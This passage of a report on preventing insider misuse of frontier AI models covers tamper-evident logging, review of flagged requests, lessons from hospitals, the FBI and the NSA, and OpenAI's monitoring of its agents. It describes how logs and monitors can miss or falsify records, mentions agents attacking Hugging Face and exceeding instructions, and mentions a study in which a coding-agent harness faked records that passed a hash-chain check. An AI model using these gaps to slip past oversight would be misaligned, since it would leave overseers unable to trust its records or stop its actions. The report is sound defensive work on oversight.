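2. The biologist asks it about a virology protocol.
3. The biologist asks it how to break into a hospital's network.
4. The grant expires.

The third request has nothing to do with the stated purpose, and the biologist would like it to disappear.

In a hash chain, each log entry gets a link that depends on that entry and all the entries before it. The first link is the hash of entry 1, the second is the hash of the first link and entry 2 together, and so on. If someone rewrites entry 3, the third link and every later link change. An auditor who recorded the last link before the change can recompute the chain and will get a different value. Deleting an entry or swapping two of them also changes the last link.

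A chain is slow to check, however. Someone who holds only the latest link can confirm that a particular entry is in the log only if the company supplies a hash for every later entry. For an average entry in a year's log, that means 365 million hashes, or about 12 gigabytes.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. If the hashes of the four entries are A, B, C and D, the company hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D together to get CD. It then hashes AB and CD together to get a single value, the root. If entry 3 changes, C, CD and the root all change.

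To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the entry and two hashes, D and AB. The auditor hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result matches the root the auditor already holds, the entry is in the log and nobody has altered it. The two hashes form a 64-byte inclusion proof and reveal nothing readable about the other entries.

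Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. At 2 million requests a day, the developer logs 730 million entries a year. Twenty-nine doublings cover about 537 million entries and 30 cover about 1.07 billion, so a proof for a year's log needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains an earlier version unchanged. An auditor who noted the root after entry 2 has AB. In the evening the company supplies the new root and CD. The auditor combines AB with CD, and if the result equals the new root, the first two entries are unchanged. Most log sizes require more hashes than this, but the number grows as slowly as it does for inclusion proofs. The auditor does not need to read any entries, so someone without clearance to see the company's research can do this check.

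These methods are older than AI agents. In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed a log for computers that an intruder might take over. The computer protects each entry with a secret key, derives a new key from it and destroys the old one. An intruder therefore cannot forge entries made before the takeover. According to *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), the scheme requires careful key management, and a checker has to go through the entries in order.

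Crosby and Wallach later developed tree-based logs with short proofs. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. Certificate Transparency then applied Merkle trees across the internet. It keeps public logs of the certificates that verify websites' identities, so that website owners can discover certificates issued without their permission.

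### Why someone outside must hold a copy

A changed root exposes tampering only if someone has the original root to compare it with. If the developer holds every copy of the entries, links and roots, anyone who controls the systems that store them can rewrite the whole log, and the new version will pass every check. In tests of *AuditWeave* (2026), a software library for tamper-evident records, one processor core chained about 44,600 events per second. At that speed, recomputing a year of the developer's log would take four and a half hours.

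Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. A hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the final entry because no later link depends on that entry. Adding a Merkle tree exposed all ten. These results apply only to an intruder who does not recompute the later hashes, since recomputing them would leave no mismatch. The test also included ten forks, in which the log's keeper maintains two versions and shows them to different people. The chain and the tree exposed none of the forks, since each version was valid by itself. Comparing the log with Merkle roots held externally exposed all ten.

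The simplest protection is to send each new root to someone the developer does not control, such as an auditor or a government institute. A person can still rewrite any entries added since the last root went out. At the invented developer, that is about 83,000 entries if roots go out hourly and about 1,400 if they go out every minute.

A timestamping service signs the root together with the time, which proves that the log existed in that form by then and prevents anyone from backdating a new version. But a company could obtain timestamps for two different logs. Witnesses guard against this by remembering the last root they signed and requiring a consistency proof before signing the next one, so they will refuse a version that is missing an old entry. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, notes that Certificate Transparency identified the danger of showing different logs to different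 people but left the remedy to later work. Syta and colleagues supplied one by having a group of witnesses jointly sign each root.

Roots can show that an entry changed, but nobody can reconstruct the original from them. To recover it, the company needs a full copy of the log, with the texts encrypted, stored elsewhere and controlled by people who cannot alter the first copy.

Designers disagree about how independent of the operator a log's storage must be. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and storage that cannot be overwritten sufficient for internal audits. Brömme objects that everyone must still trust the operator if the log stays within the operator's own domain. Brömme has the stronger argument when a developer also wants to constrain its executives, because they could replace the storage along with its contents.

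Several of the new designs publish roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. This works even when two parties haven't agreed beforehand on who will keep the record. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues project for a low-cost blockchain, publishing one root a minute would cost about $1,200 a year. But a developer can choose its auditors and witnesses in advance, so it probably doesn't need a blockchain.

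### What it costs to run

Bindschaedler and colleagues found that recording an agent action with a chain, a tree and outside copies of the roots took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging. Each entry took up 512 bytes instead of 272. At those rates, the developer's 2 million daily requests would need about a minute and a half of processing and one gigabyte of storage.

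Zhang reports a much slower prototype, which also checks permissions and writes every action to a database. It takes up to 1.3 milliseconds per action and handles about 400 actions per second, while the developer averages 23 requests per second. However, the prototype reloads all its stored hashes for each new entry, which made a test with 100,000 entries impractical. The developer would reach that number in 72 minutes. Merkle trees in general do not have this fault.

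Seyedkazemi Ardebili used 314 machines to test a system that uploads a signed record of each agent run. The system lost no records, but it accepted only about 62 uploads per second, and the slowest 1% of uploads took almost 27 seconds or longer.

The designers tested their own systems, mostly with artificial workloads, and none of the tests took place at a frontier developer. But a model usually takes a second or more to answer, so the added delay would matter only if it were thousands of times longer than measured.

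### Deleting text while the log still checks

Staff sometimes paste passwords, medical details or other people's data into a request, and the company may have to delete them. Removing the whole entry would break the chain. Instead, the entry can hold only a fingerprint of the text, with the text itself stored elsewhere and encrypted with its own key. The company can then destroy that key to make the text unreadable. In the four-entry example, entry 3 would still show that the biologist sent a request at a certain time under a certain grant, and its hash and the root would not change.

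*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a system that clears encrypted texts once they pass the retention period, keeps their rows in the log, and adds an entry recording the deletion.

Destroying a text's key makes the text unreadable only if nobody can recover the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate each text's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can recalculate it. To delete one text, the company therefore has to protect the texts it wants to keep with a new batch key, then destroy the old one. Giving every text its own random key avoids this problem, and a year's worth of keys would take up only about 23 gigabytes. With either method, the company also has to destroy any backups of the destroyed keys.

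The fingerprint can also reveal a short text, because someone could hash likely requests until one matches. This guessing fails if the company adds a long random number to each text before hashing it and destroys the number together with the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that destroying keys may not satisfy European data-protection law, depending on the jurisdiction and what the remaining metadata reveals.

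Separate keys also help with inspection, because the company can give an investigator the keys to three texts out of a thousand without opening the rest.

The biologist could also destroy evidence by calling the question about the hospital private and asking the company to erase it. Deleting a single text should therefore need approval from someone outside the requester's team, and the company should block deletions in any record under investigation.

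### Entries that nobody made

The methods described so far address integrity, which means that nobody has altered the entries since they were written. Cryptography cannot ensure that the log is complete, with an entry for every relevant action. If the biologist's third request never reaches the log, the other three entries still form a valid chain.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed with coding agents that a hash chain can miss records that were false when written. The program that runs a coding agent is called a harness, and it usually writes the only record of what the agent did. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

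Logs sometimes also omit actions when nobody has tampered with them. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected the reply and logged neither it nor the rejection. Its logs left out tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model. Everything the logs did contain was true, so a reader had no reason to suspect a gap.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for records that reveal tampering. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, the most discriminating of three AI readers flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%.

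A second record worked far better. The researchers kept their own ledger of the messages passing between the harness and the model, and compared it with the harness's record to find messages that had been left out or made up. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The alterations were artificial and the tasks were all in software, but the comparison does not depend on what the agent was doing. For the method to work, the ledger's keeper must be honest and separate from whoever writes the harness's record.

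None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record of use that would show tampering. A frontier developer is well placed to create one because it runs both the agents and the model service. The model service could log every request, the permission server could log every grant, and the cluster could log every job, with a different team in charge of each log. A researcher who loaded the weights directly would leave nothing in the model service's log, but would still need accelerators, so the job would appear in the cluster's log. Auditors can test how well the logs match.

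Without a second record, a log that shows no violations supports only weak conclusions. Zhao notes that one unapproved external email is enough to disprove the claim that a person approved them all, even if half the log is missing. To support the claim, the company also has to show that the log captured every email.

Design choices also affect how complete the log is. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system drops entries when the recorder cannot keep up, so that recording never delays the agent. In ten test scenarios it captured every expected model call but only about 65% of the expected record overall, because it does not yet cover some kinds of event. A developer should instead refuse requests to its helpful-only version while the recorder is down. For everyday coding, where a stoppage would idle hundreds of people, the developer could store entries on the local machine for a few minutes and refuse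 requests only if the outage continues.

Refused requests belong in the log too. Zhang's prototype leaves them out because every attempt uses up part of an agent's fixed budget, which limits how long it can keep probing. Kodathala's system records every decision, including refusals. Recording refusals is better for a company worried about insiders, because an employee's ten failed attempts to open a file of model weights are a warning sign.

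## Reviewing the records for misuse

A complete and unaltered log helps against misuse only if somebody examines it. The invented developer's log contains the biologist's question about breaking into a hospital's network, but it also contains about 2 million other requests from the same day, so nobody will find the question by chance. Review is easier if the company first combines the records of its model services, permission server and cluster, as Anthropic plans to do.

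### From log entry to finding

The simplest check is to search the records for a list of forbidden acts. A program can flag a request made under an expired grant, a vendor's key used on the wrong model, or an employee's account that opens a file of weights. A match is usually worth having a person review. But rules catch only the misuse that someone anticipated, and the biologist, who had a valid grant for a permitted model, broke none of these. Hospitals often use similar rules to flag staff who open the record of a relative or co-worker. Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems*, noted that there had been little scientific study of how well such rules find inappropriate behaviour.

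Another program can compare each person's requests with their past use, or with the use of colleagues in the same job. It might flag a biologist who normally sends 200 requests in a session but has sent 1,900. Most unusual use is innocent, because people change projects and work odd hours before a deadline. A patient employee can also start with minor misuse and increase it slowly, so that it comes to look normal.

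An AI classifier can read the text itself, score it for content such as hacking or weapons, and compare it with the purpose stated on the grant. This check is the most likely to flag the hospital question.

Someone outside the biologist's team then reads the flagged request, the surrounding conversation and the grant. Many cases will end there, for example because the biologist pasted a colleague's message by mistake.

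If the reviewer cannot explain the request, the company opens an investigation. It should block deletion of the related texts before questioning the biologist. Investigators then compare the records of other systems, partly to find out whether an agent sent the request without the biologist's knowledge.

Finally, the reviewer records the outcome and the reasons for it, even when the request was harmless. The outcome might be misuse, an honest mistake, an agent that exceeded its instructions, permitted use or an unresolved case. Reviewers can use these records to see which checks lead to findings and which only create work.

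### Two thousand false flags a day

Suppose one of 2 million requests in a day is misuse. A classifier that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests will produce about 2,000 false flags and, on average, 0.9 correct ones, so fewer than one flag in 2,000 will be correct.

At 12 minutes a flag, a reviewer can read 40 flags a day, so five reviewers can read 200, or a tenth of all flags. A request that misuses the model therefore has about a 9% chance of being flagged by the classifier and then read by a reviewer. An employee who misused a model once would probably escape notice. An employee who did so once every working day for a month would have about an 85% chance of having at least one of the requests read.

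The reviewer also has to recognise misuse when it appears. At these rates, each reviewer would see a real case about once every 56 working days, after roughly 2,200 false alarms. The testers in Anthropic's approval experiment became less alert after only 50 prompts.

Hiring 50 reviewers would clear the queue, but nearly every flag would still be false. The company could raise the classifier's threshold for flagging requests, but it would then miss more real misuse.

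### Explaining requests instead of looking for odd ones

Hospitals face a similar problem, because many more employees can open a patient's record than have a reason to. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, searched a hospital's other data for an innocent reason for each access, so that auditors would need to examine only the accesses without one.

Researchers used a week's log from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users, to look for explanations of why employees opened patients' records. An explanation is a path through the hospital's databases that leads from the patient to the employee who opened the record. If Alice has an appointment with Dr. Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her record. An appointment with another doctor explains Dr. Dave's access only if the data also show that the two doctors work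 together. The researchers wrote some of these patterns by hand and showed that algorithms could find common ones for an administrator to approve.

Simple patterns explained about 90% of accesses in the log, most of them by an employee who had opened the same record before. Among first accesses, appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11%, since an appointment names the doctor but not the nurse. The researchers then inferred which employees work together from the records they open in common. With these groups added, the patterns explained over 94% of accesses on the test day.

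At that rate, about 270,000 accesses in a week would remain unexplained, and the developer's five reviewers would need more than five years to read them. Explanations can therefore narrow the search, but another check has to rank the remaining accesses.

Some explanations are also wrong. The researchers mixed in an equal number of fake accesses, each pairing a random employee with a random patient. In one version of the test, about a third of the accesses that the patterns explained were fake. Real snooping would probably be harder to spot than these random pairs, because employees may look up people they work with. The repeat-access pattern is especially weak, since once an employee has snooped on a patient, it explains every later look at that patient's record. The study measured how much reading the method could save and did not test it on known cases of misuse.

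The method is better than comparing people with their usual behaviour at picking out a single improper access by someone who otherwise behaves well, as may have happened when hospital staff opened Britney Spears's record in 2008. Fabbri and LeFevre later used patients' diagnoses to explain accesses (*Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, 2012). A commercial tool followed, which its inventors say filters out 95–99% of accesses (presentation in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses*, 2017).

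At an AI company, the equivalent of a hospital appointment is an open project, an assigned code change or an approved test plan. The program can also compare each request with the purpose stated on the access grant. The match is looser than in a hospital because exploratory research leaves few such records. A biologist on a real virology project who wants virology answers for a bad reason would also pass the check.

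### Reducing the number of flags

The developer could reduce the reviewers' work by using explanations, a second AI check or a narrower scope. The figures below assume one real case of misuse a day and the same classifier as before.

| Method | False flags a day | Share of flags that are right | Chance that a reviewer reads the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on every request | 2,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 9% |
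| Classifier only on requests that project records do not explain | 120 | 1 in 134 | 90%, if the records do not explain the misuse |
| Classifier on every request, then a second AI check on each flag | 100 | 1 in 125 | 81% |
| Classifier on the helpful-only version alone | 20 | 1 in 23 | 90%, if the misuse involved that version |

The second row uses the hospital's 94%, which may be too optimistic for an AI company. In the third row, a slower and more capable AI system reads the whole session and dismisses 95% of the false flags but also 10% of the real ones. It needs information the first classifier lacked, such as the rest of the conversation, or it will tend to repeat the same mistakes. Anthropic searched its contractors' unfiltered exchanges in similar stages.

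The last row depends least on guesses about AI. The 200 monthly grants for the helpful-only version allow at most 400,000 requests, or 20,000 per working day. The company could also have someone review every grant, which would give each of the five reviewers two a day. They could compare an AI-written summary of each session with its stated purpose and read a sample of the requests. Limiting review to the helpful-only version does nothing about misuse of the standard model.

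If staff strayed from the stated purpose in ten of the month's 200 grants, a random check of 20 grants would have about a two-thirds chance of including at least one of the ten. Random checks are nearly useless for finding one bad request in 2 million. To learn whether the classifier catches 90% of misuse, the company needs to plant realistic test cases without telling the reviewers.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

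The FBI's use of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a rare case with public figures from before and after reforms to staff searches. Section 702 lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their messages to and from Americans. The FBI receives part of this collection, and its staff can search that part by name, phone number or email address. Each search must aim to retrieve foreign intelligence, be reasonably tailored to that aim and rest on specific facts that make a relevant result likely.

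According to the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), department lawyers began finding many more improper FBI searches in about 2016. Many happened because staff misunderstood the standard. Others came from batch jobs, in which one faulty setting could produce many improper searches. In 2019 the FBI began requiring staff to write down a justification for each search about an American, but the lawyers still found significant violations in 2020 and 2021.

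The published counts fell steeply after later reforms. The Record reported those for 2021 and 2022. The rest are in the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies.

| Year to November | Searches about Americans | Rules that changed around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Staff already had to write justifications |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Staff must choose to include Section 702 data, and lawyers approve large batches |
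| 2023 | 57,094 | Penalties increase for repeated violations |
| 2024 | 5,518 | From April, a supervisor or lawyer approves each search, and Justice Department lawyers audit it within 180 days |
| 2025 | 7,413 | No major change |

The FBI credited the 2022 fall in searches about US citizens to the opt-in setting and to lawyers' approval of batches of more than 100 searches, according to The Hill's *Surveillance queries of US citizens drop*. These changes seem to have affected the number of searches more than written justifications did. The counting method also makes careless batches very visible, because if one of 50 searches in a batch concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50.

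Compliance also improved. The FBI's internal auditors found a 96% compliance rate after the reforms of 2021 and 2022, HSToday reported. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the inspector general put the rate at 98.6% for the year to April 2025 and attributed most of the remaining violations to administrative mistakes such as typing errors. The inspector general relied on the department lawyers' judgements and did not assess individual searches.

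These rates cover only the activity that the FBI recorded as searches. Staff could also use a filter to narrow their results to particular people, including Americans. IBTimes UK, summarising press accounts of a secret court ruling of March 17, 2026, reports that analysts used such filters without the approvals, justifications and records that the law requires. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, notes that the audits and the annual count also missed unlogged searches. The Justice Department has since concluded that using the filter counts as searching, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026).

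*Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet from the same month as the ruling, gives a compliance rate of 98.9%. According to the fact sheet, after a violation the FBI immediately suspends the access of the staff involved, and the Justice Department reports the incident to the court and to Congress. An AI company could adopt a similar rule for its most dangerous models, with its board in place of Congress.

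The lawyers can audit every search because there are so few, whereas the invented developer's staff and agents send 7,413 requests in a little over five minutes. Even with so few searches, the FBI's audit office had more than a dozen vacancies, and its reviews duplicated the lawyers' work. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses worried that staff had stopped running searches they should run. Safety researchers might similarly avoid the helpful-only version if they were questioned about every session.

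### OpenAI's monitoring of its agents

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a much faster kind of review, which the company built to watch AI agents rather than employees. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before, and early tests suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability.

Classifiers first inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more computing power than the last. The investigators examine the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

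OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting concerning activity. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour after the system detects the activity. But the teams are expected to pause it if they are still unsure, whereas no one acts on an unread flag in the invented developer's queue.

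OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies widely between jobs. At that rate, if the invented developer ran its internal models on 2,000 accelerators, it would need about 400 more to monitor them. The Next Web noted that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors. OpenAI's post also doesn't include a false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much work the alerts create.

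Before August, OpenAI monitored only some of the training and inference that used tools. It had concentrated on internal deployments and reinforcement learning for its frontier models, which it considered the riskiest work. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as its Sol model, and for all inference with Astra that uses tools. While it extended the monitoring and secured its research systems, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it published the post, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

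### Applying agent monitoring to staff

Starting with checks that use few resources and saving the more demanding ones for later would work just as well for staff. A classifier can detect weapons instructions in a model's answers whether an AI agent or a biologist asked the question. The rule about pausing when in doubt is also useful for actions that nobody can undo, such as copying weights.

Other parts of OpenAI's system would work less well for reviewing employees' use. Its classifiers look for signs that the model is misbehaving, but there may be none if an employee has deceived the model with a false story about an authorised test. Investigators can also read some of an agent's reasoning. For an employee, the closest equivalent is the purpose stated on the access grant, and people can lie about that.

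Pausing an agent only delays its work, but suspending an employee's access over a flag that was probably false may make colleagues trust them less. To be fair to staff, the company could pause the session or the computing job first and suspend the person's access only after a reviewer has looked at the evidence.

The alert must also reach the right people. In July 2026, OpenAI described an earlier monitor that paused an agent's session and alerted the user, who could then let the agent continue. If the user is the one misusing the model, this leaves the decision to the suspect, as do the prompts that Claude Code's auto mode falls back on. Even an alert to the research team could reach the suspect or a close colleague. Alerts about employees should go to at least two reviewers outside the employee's team.

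Employees may also misuse a model over several weeks through requests that each look harmless. The company could have an AI system summarise each person's use every month and flag suspicious summaries. If one of the 600 people with access to the newest model is misusing it, a system that catches misuse 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about six false flags and usually one correct one. About one flag in eight would be right, even though the false-alarm rate is ten times that of the request classifier, because the system checks 600 people instead of 2 million requests. A monthly summary could easily miss a single bad request like the biologist's, so the company would still need the daily checks.

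## Administrators, emergency access and executives

The controls described so far run on systems that a few people maintain. If each of the invented developer's 12 administrators can change permissions, systems and logs, any of them could give a friend the helpful-only version and switch off recording for an hour. An executive without the technical rights to do this could order an administrator to do it.

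### Dividing the administrators' powers

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue that the SL5 draft adapts, warns that people with privileged access may block an audit of their own actions or alter the audit records. One of its controls therefore lets only some privileged users manage logging. The invented developer could divide the work as follows, keeping the five log reviewers separate from the 12 administrators.

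| Group | What it can do | What it cannot do | Who would notice misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five system administrators | Maintain the cluster and the model services | Grant access or change what the log records | Reviewers, who can read the commands they ran |
| Four access administrators | Carry out approved grants and cancel old ones | Approve requests or grant themselves anything | Reviewers, who compare each grant with its approval |
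| Three log keepers | Store the logs and maintain the recording software | Use restricted models or delete entries alone | Whoever holds the outside copies of the log's roots |
| Five reviewers | Read the logs and open investigations | Change logs or permissions | Log keepers, who record every search |

The division fails if an access administrator can join the log keepers' group. Any change to a group's membership should need approval from someone outside it, and the log system should have its own list of permissions that access administrators cannot edit. System administrators could also reach the log if it sat on a machine they maintain. NIST suggests storing records on a physically different system from the one being audited. It also offers the option of using a different operating system, so that a flaw in one does not expose the other.

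Another NIST control requires two authorized people to approve moving or deleting audit information. It doesn't cover switching off recording, which prevents entries from being created in the first place. A separate NIST control covers changes to what a system logs and lets authorized people make them quickly during an incident. A developer should require two people to approve those changes as well. With three log keepers there are only three possible pairs, so the second approver should come from another department, such as legal.

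NIST also calls for alerts when logging fails and when someone tampers with the records, but lets each organisation choose who receives them. The alerts should go to the reviewers, since an administrator may have caused the failure and a deliberate stoppage can look like a broken disk at first. It also helps to have the recorder write a routine entry every minute, because the first missing entry shows when recording stopped.

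Suppose each administrator has a 1% chance in any year of turning corrupt or losing control of an account. If all 12 can do everything, there is about an 11% chance that at least one of them could both misuse a model and hide it. Under the division above, misusing a model and hiding it would take both one of the three log keepers and one of the other nine administrators. If their failures are unrelated, the chance of that is about 0.3%. There is still an almost 9% chance that at least one of those nine could misuse a model, but the log would show it.

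### Emergency access

Dividing powers among staff causes delays when something breaks at night and the person with the right access is asleep. Many systems therefore have an emergency route that skips normal approval, usually called *break-glass access*. Hospitals rely on it heavily. Most electronic patient record systems have it, according to *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*.

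Suppose the invented developer's permission server fails at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The model services refuse every request, and the engineer on duty cannot log in to repair the server because it also checks engineers' permissions. A sound procedure would have five steps:

1. The engineer opens a sealed credential, an administrator login that nobody uses day to day. A digital vault holds it and records who opens it.
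2. Before releasing the login, the vault asks for a reason, which must name the fault and the system affected.
3. The vault immediately notifies the head of security and a reviewer. Nobody on the engineer's team can stop the notice.
4. The login expires after an hour, and the vault changes the password so that a copy is useless.
5. On the next working day, someone who had no part in the incident compares the engineer's commands with the stated reason and records a verdict.

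The vault and the recorder must not depend on the systems that might fail, or a failure will lock the engineer out of both. The emergency login should open only what a repair needs and should not allow anyone to delete logs or copy weights. NIST waives its two-person control on audit information only when an immediate response is necessary for public and environmental safety. It is hard to imagine an outage at an AI company that would require one person to delete a log immediately.

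### When the exception becomes routine

The best-known evidence on overuse comes from Norway. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital record system in which staff could temporarily extend their basic privileges when they needed to, and an administrator could review each case afterwards. In one month, staff used these extensions to open the records of about 54% of 99,352 patients. About 43% of the 12,258 users extended their privileges, more than 295,000 times in all, or roughly 56 times each.

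Røstad and Edsberg concluded that staff used the mechanism too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. Auditing the log was also not feasible, because it was so large and the reasons staff gave were uninformative. At two minutes an entry, reading one month's uses would take about 60 people working full time. A Norwegian thesis, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, used simulation and also found that a complete audit was not feasible at a large hospital. Checking even a few per cent of the entries was a very large job.

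The staff had a good reason to use the exception so often. Røstad's later doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that care is often unpredictable and hard to govern with strict rules, and that in a crisis access to information takes precedence over privacy. If so many people need an exception, the ordinary permissions are probably wrong. The thesis recommends designing access rules around the processes of care.

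An AI company can be stricter than a hospital, because an hour's delay usually loses it money rather than endangering a patient's life. It should also limit who may use the emergency route. If all 600 people with access to the newest model could use the route, and did so as often as the hospital's users, there would be about 14,400 uses a month. At half an hour per review, that would occupy 45 full-time reviewers. If only the 12 administrators could use it, and they did so six times a month in total, the reviews would take three hours a month.

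The company could track how often staff use emergency access, what share of eligible staff rely on it, and in what share of cases the reviewer agreed that there was an emergency. It should also count reasons that explain nothing, such as "urgent". A third use in a month for the same fault suggests that the engineer on duty needs an ordinary, expiring grant for that repair. A year with no uses may mean that staff have kept an old shared password for emergencies. A drill would show whether the sealed login works and whether people know how to get it.

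### The NSA's two-person rule

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, announced a two-person rule for administrators after one of the largest leaks in its history. Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, according to a later estimate by government auditors.

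At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on June 18, 2013, General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, described a system administrator as someone who helps to "set the conditions, the auditing and stuff" on part of a network. The agency had about a thousand system administrators, most of them contractors. Alexander called misuse of that authority "a huge problem" and said the agency was working on a two-person rule and a way to block people from taking information out.

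The NSA already had much tighter controls on some of its analysts. Only 22 people could approve a phone number for a search of its database of Americans' call records, and the Justice Department sampled the searches every 90 days. Alexander said he was not aware that Snowden had ever had access to that database, which required special certificates. So the agency had restricted its most controversial data quite well, but a contractor working as an administrator could still take a vast number of other files.

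The proposal under study would have required two people with comparable authority and experience to be present before anyone could open highly sensitive data, even for system administration, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*. A month later, Alexander said the agency had developed a rule that two administrators must work at the same time to reach key information, Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013) reported. He expected the rule to take time to spread because some 15,000 sites needed fixing, according to LinuxSecurity's *In an effort to lock the barn door*.

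Three years later, the Defense Department Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined part of this work, after Congress required an assessment. The NSA had begun 40 security measures after the leak, and in June 2015 it told the intelligence committees that 34 were complete. The auditors picked seven that they thought carried the highest risk and visited four sites.

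The auditors found two of the seven measures working effectively. The NSA had sorted its administrators into tiers with different levels of access, and it had assessed how many administrators it had and removed privileges from those who did not need them. Two more were only partly in place, including the two-person rule for entering data centres and machine rooms. At three of the four sites, the DoD Inspector General found unlocked server racks inside those rooms, and the NSA had no guidance on managing the keys. The agency also had not extended two-stage login to all its high-risk administrators. Government Executive (2017) reported this gap when a redacted version of the audit became public.

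The NSA had not effectively implemented the other three measures, which were monitoring privileged users with technology, reducing their number, and reducing the number of people allowed to move data on removable media. Before the leak, the agency did not know how many privileged users it had. It had counted them in a spreadsheet that it no longer possessed. After the leak, it revoked the privileges of a group of users, made them reapply, and reported the resulting count as a reduction. The number of privileged users then rose steadily. The list of people allowed to move data had become corrupted in the months before the leak, and their number also rose after the agency counted them again.

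The DoD Inspector General blamed the lack of a strategy defining when a measure was complete. In some cases, staff wrote the internal report on a measure after the agency had declared it finished. The NSA replied that it had made extensive progress in a short time across a vast network, and that no single measure could remove the threat. The auditors accepted that the agency could not eliminate insider risk but thought it could have done more.

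The auditors examined two-person access to rooms and did not report publicly on whether administrators worked in pairs when they issued commands remotely. They did not choose the four sites at random, and their report is heavily redacted. Still, the audit shows that a well-funded agency under congressional oversight had only partly applied a simpler form of the rule after three years. An AI company that announces such a rule should first count its administrators, and should let someone other than the project's managers decide when the rule is in place.

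### Requests from executives

Dividing powers among administrators does little if one executive can give orders to all of them. For example, the standard drafted by Thiergart and colleagues makes the company's chief security officer or a site's security manager responsible for accrediting secure facilities. That may work against foreign spies, the draft's main focus, but both officials would normally answer to the chief executive.

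Suppose the chief executive messages an administrator to ask for unlogged access to the helpful-only version, to prepare for a confidential negotiation. The administrator cannot be sure who sent the message, because an attacker who had taken over the executive's account could send the same one. NIST lists phishing aimed at senior leaders among the threats that training exercises can simulate. A rule that administrators never act on access requests outside the normal channel therefore protects the executive too, and it gives a junior employee an impersonal reason to decline.

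Through the normal channel, the chief executive would state a purpose, receive a grant that expires and appear in the log like everyone else. Executives should not have administrator accounts, so that none of them can disable a control without asking someone who might refuse or report it. An executive who orders a change to a control should sign the order digitally, so that the administrator has proof of who gave it. NIST's catalogue includes such signatures, which prevent people from later denying that they approved or sent something.

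Finding an approver for an executive's requests is harder. Everyone at the company ultimately reports to the chief executive, so a rule against approval by subordinates would disqualify all 20 approvers. A head of research might have 12 of the 20 as subordinates, which leaves eight. The chief executive's requests for restricted access need an approver whose job and pay the chief executive does not control, perhaps someone appointed by the board. This should cause little delay, because ordinary chat needs no approval and a chief executive rarely has reason to run safety tests.

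Some executive requests have to stay confidential, such as those about a merger or an investigation of the reviewers. The company can let only one outside reviewer read the text of these requests, and still record that each request took place, which model it used and for how long.

An executive who cannot change a reviewer's findings may still be able to dismiss the reviewer, cut the team's budget or put a loyal manager in charge. A company cannot ban reorganisations, but it can make them easier to notice. The access system could automatically notify the board and the outside auditor when a reviewer's access is removed. Open cases would pass to a reviewer the executive did not choose, and the departing reviewer could report directly to the board. If one of the five reviewers leaves in a typical year, two departures in the month after a finding about an executive would deserve an explanation.

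There is little direct evidence that such rules restrain chief executives. A chief executive with a compliant board could remove all these protections, though not without being noticed.

### Checking the reviewers

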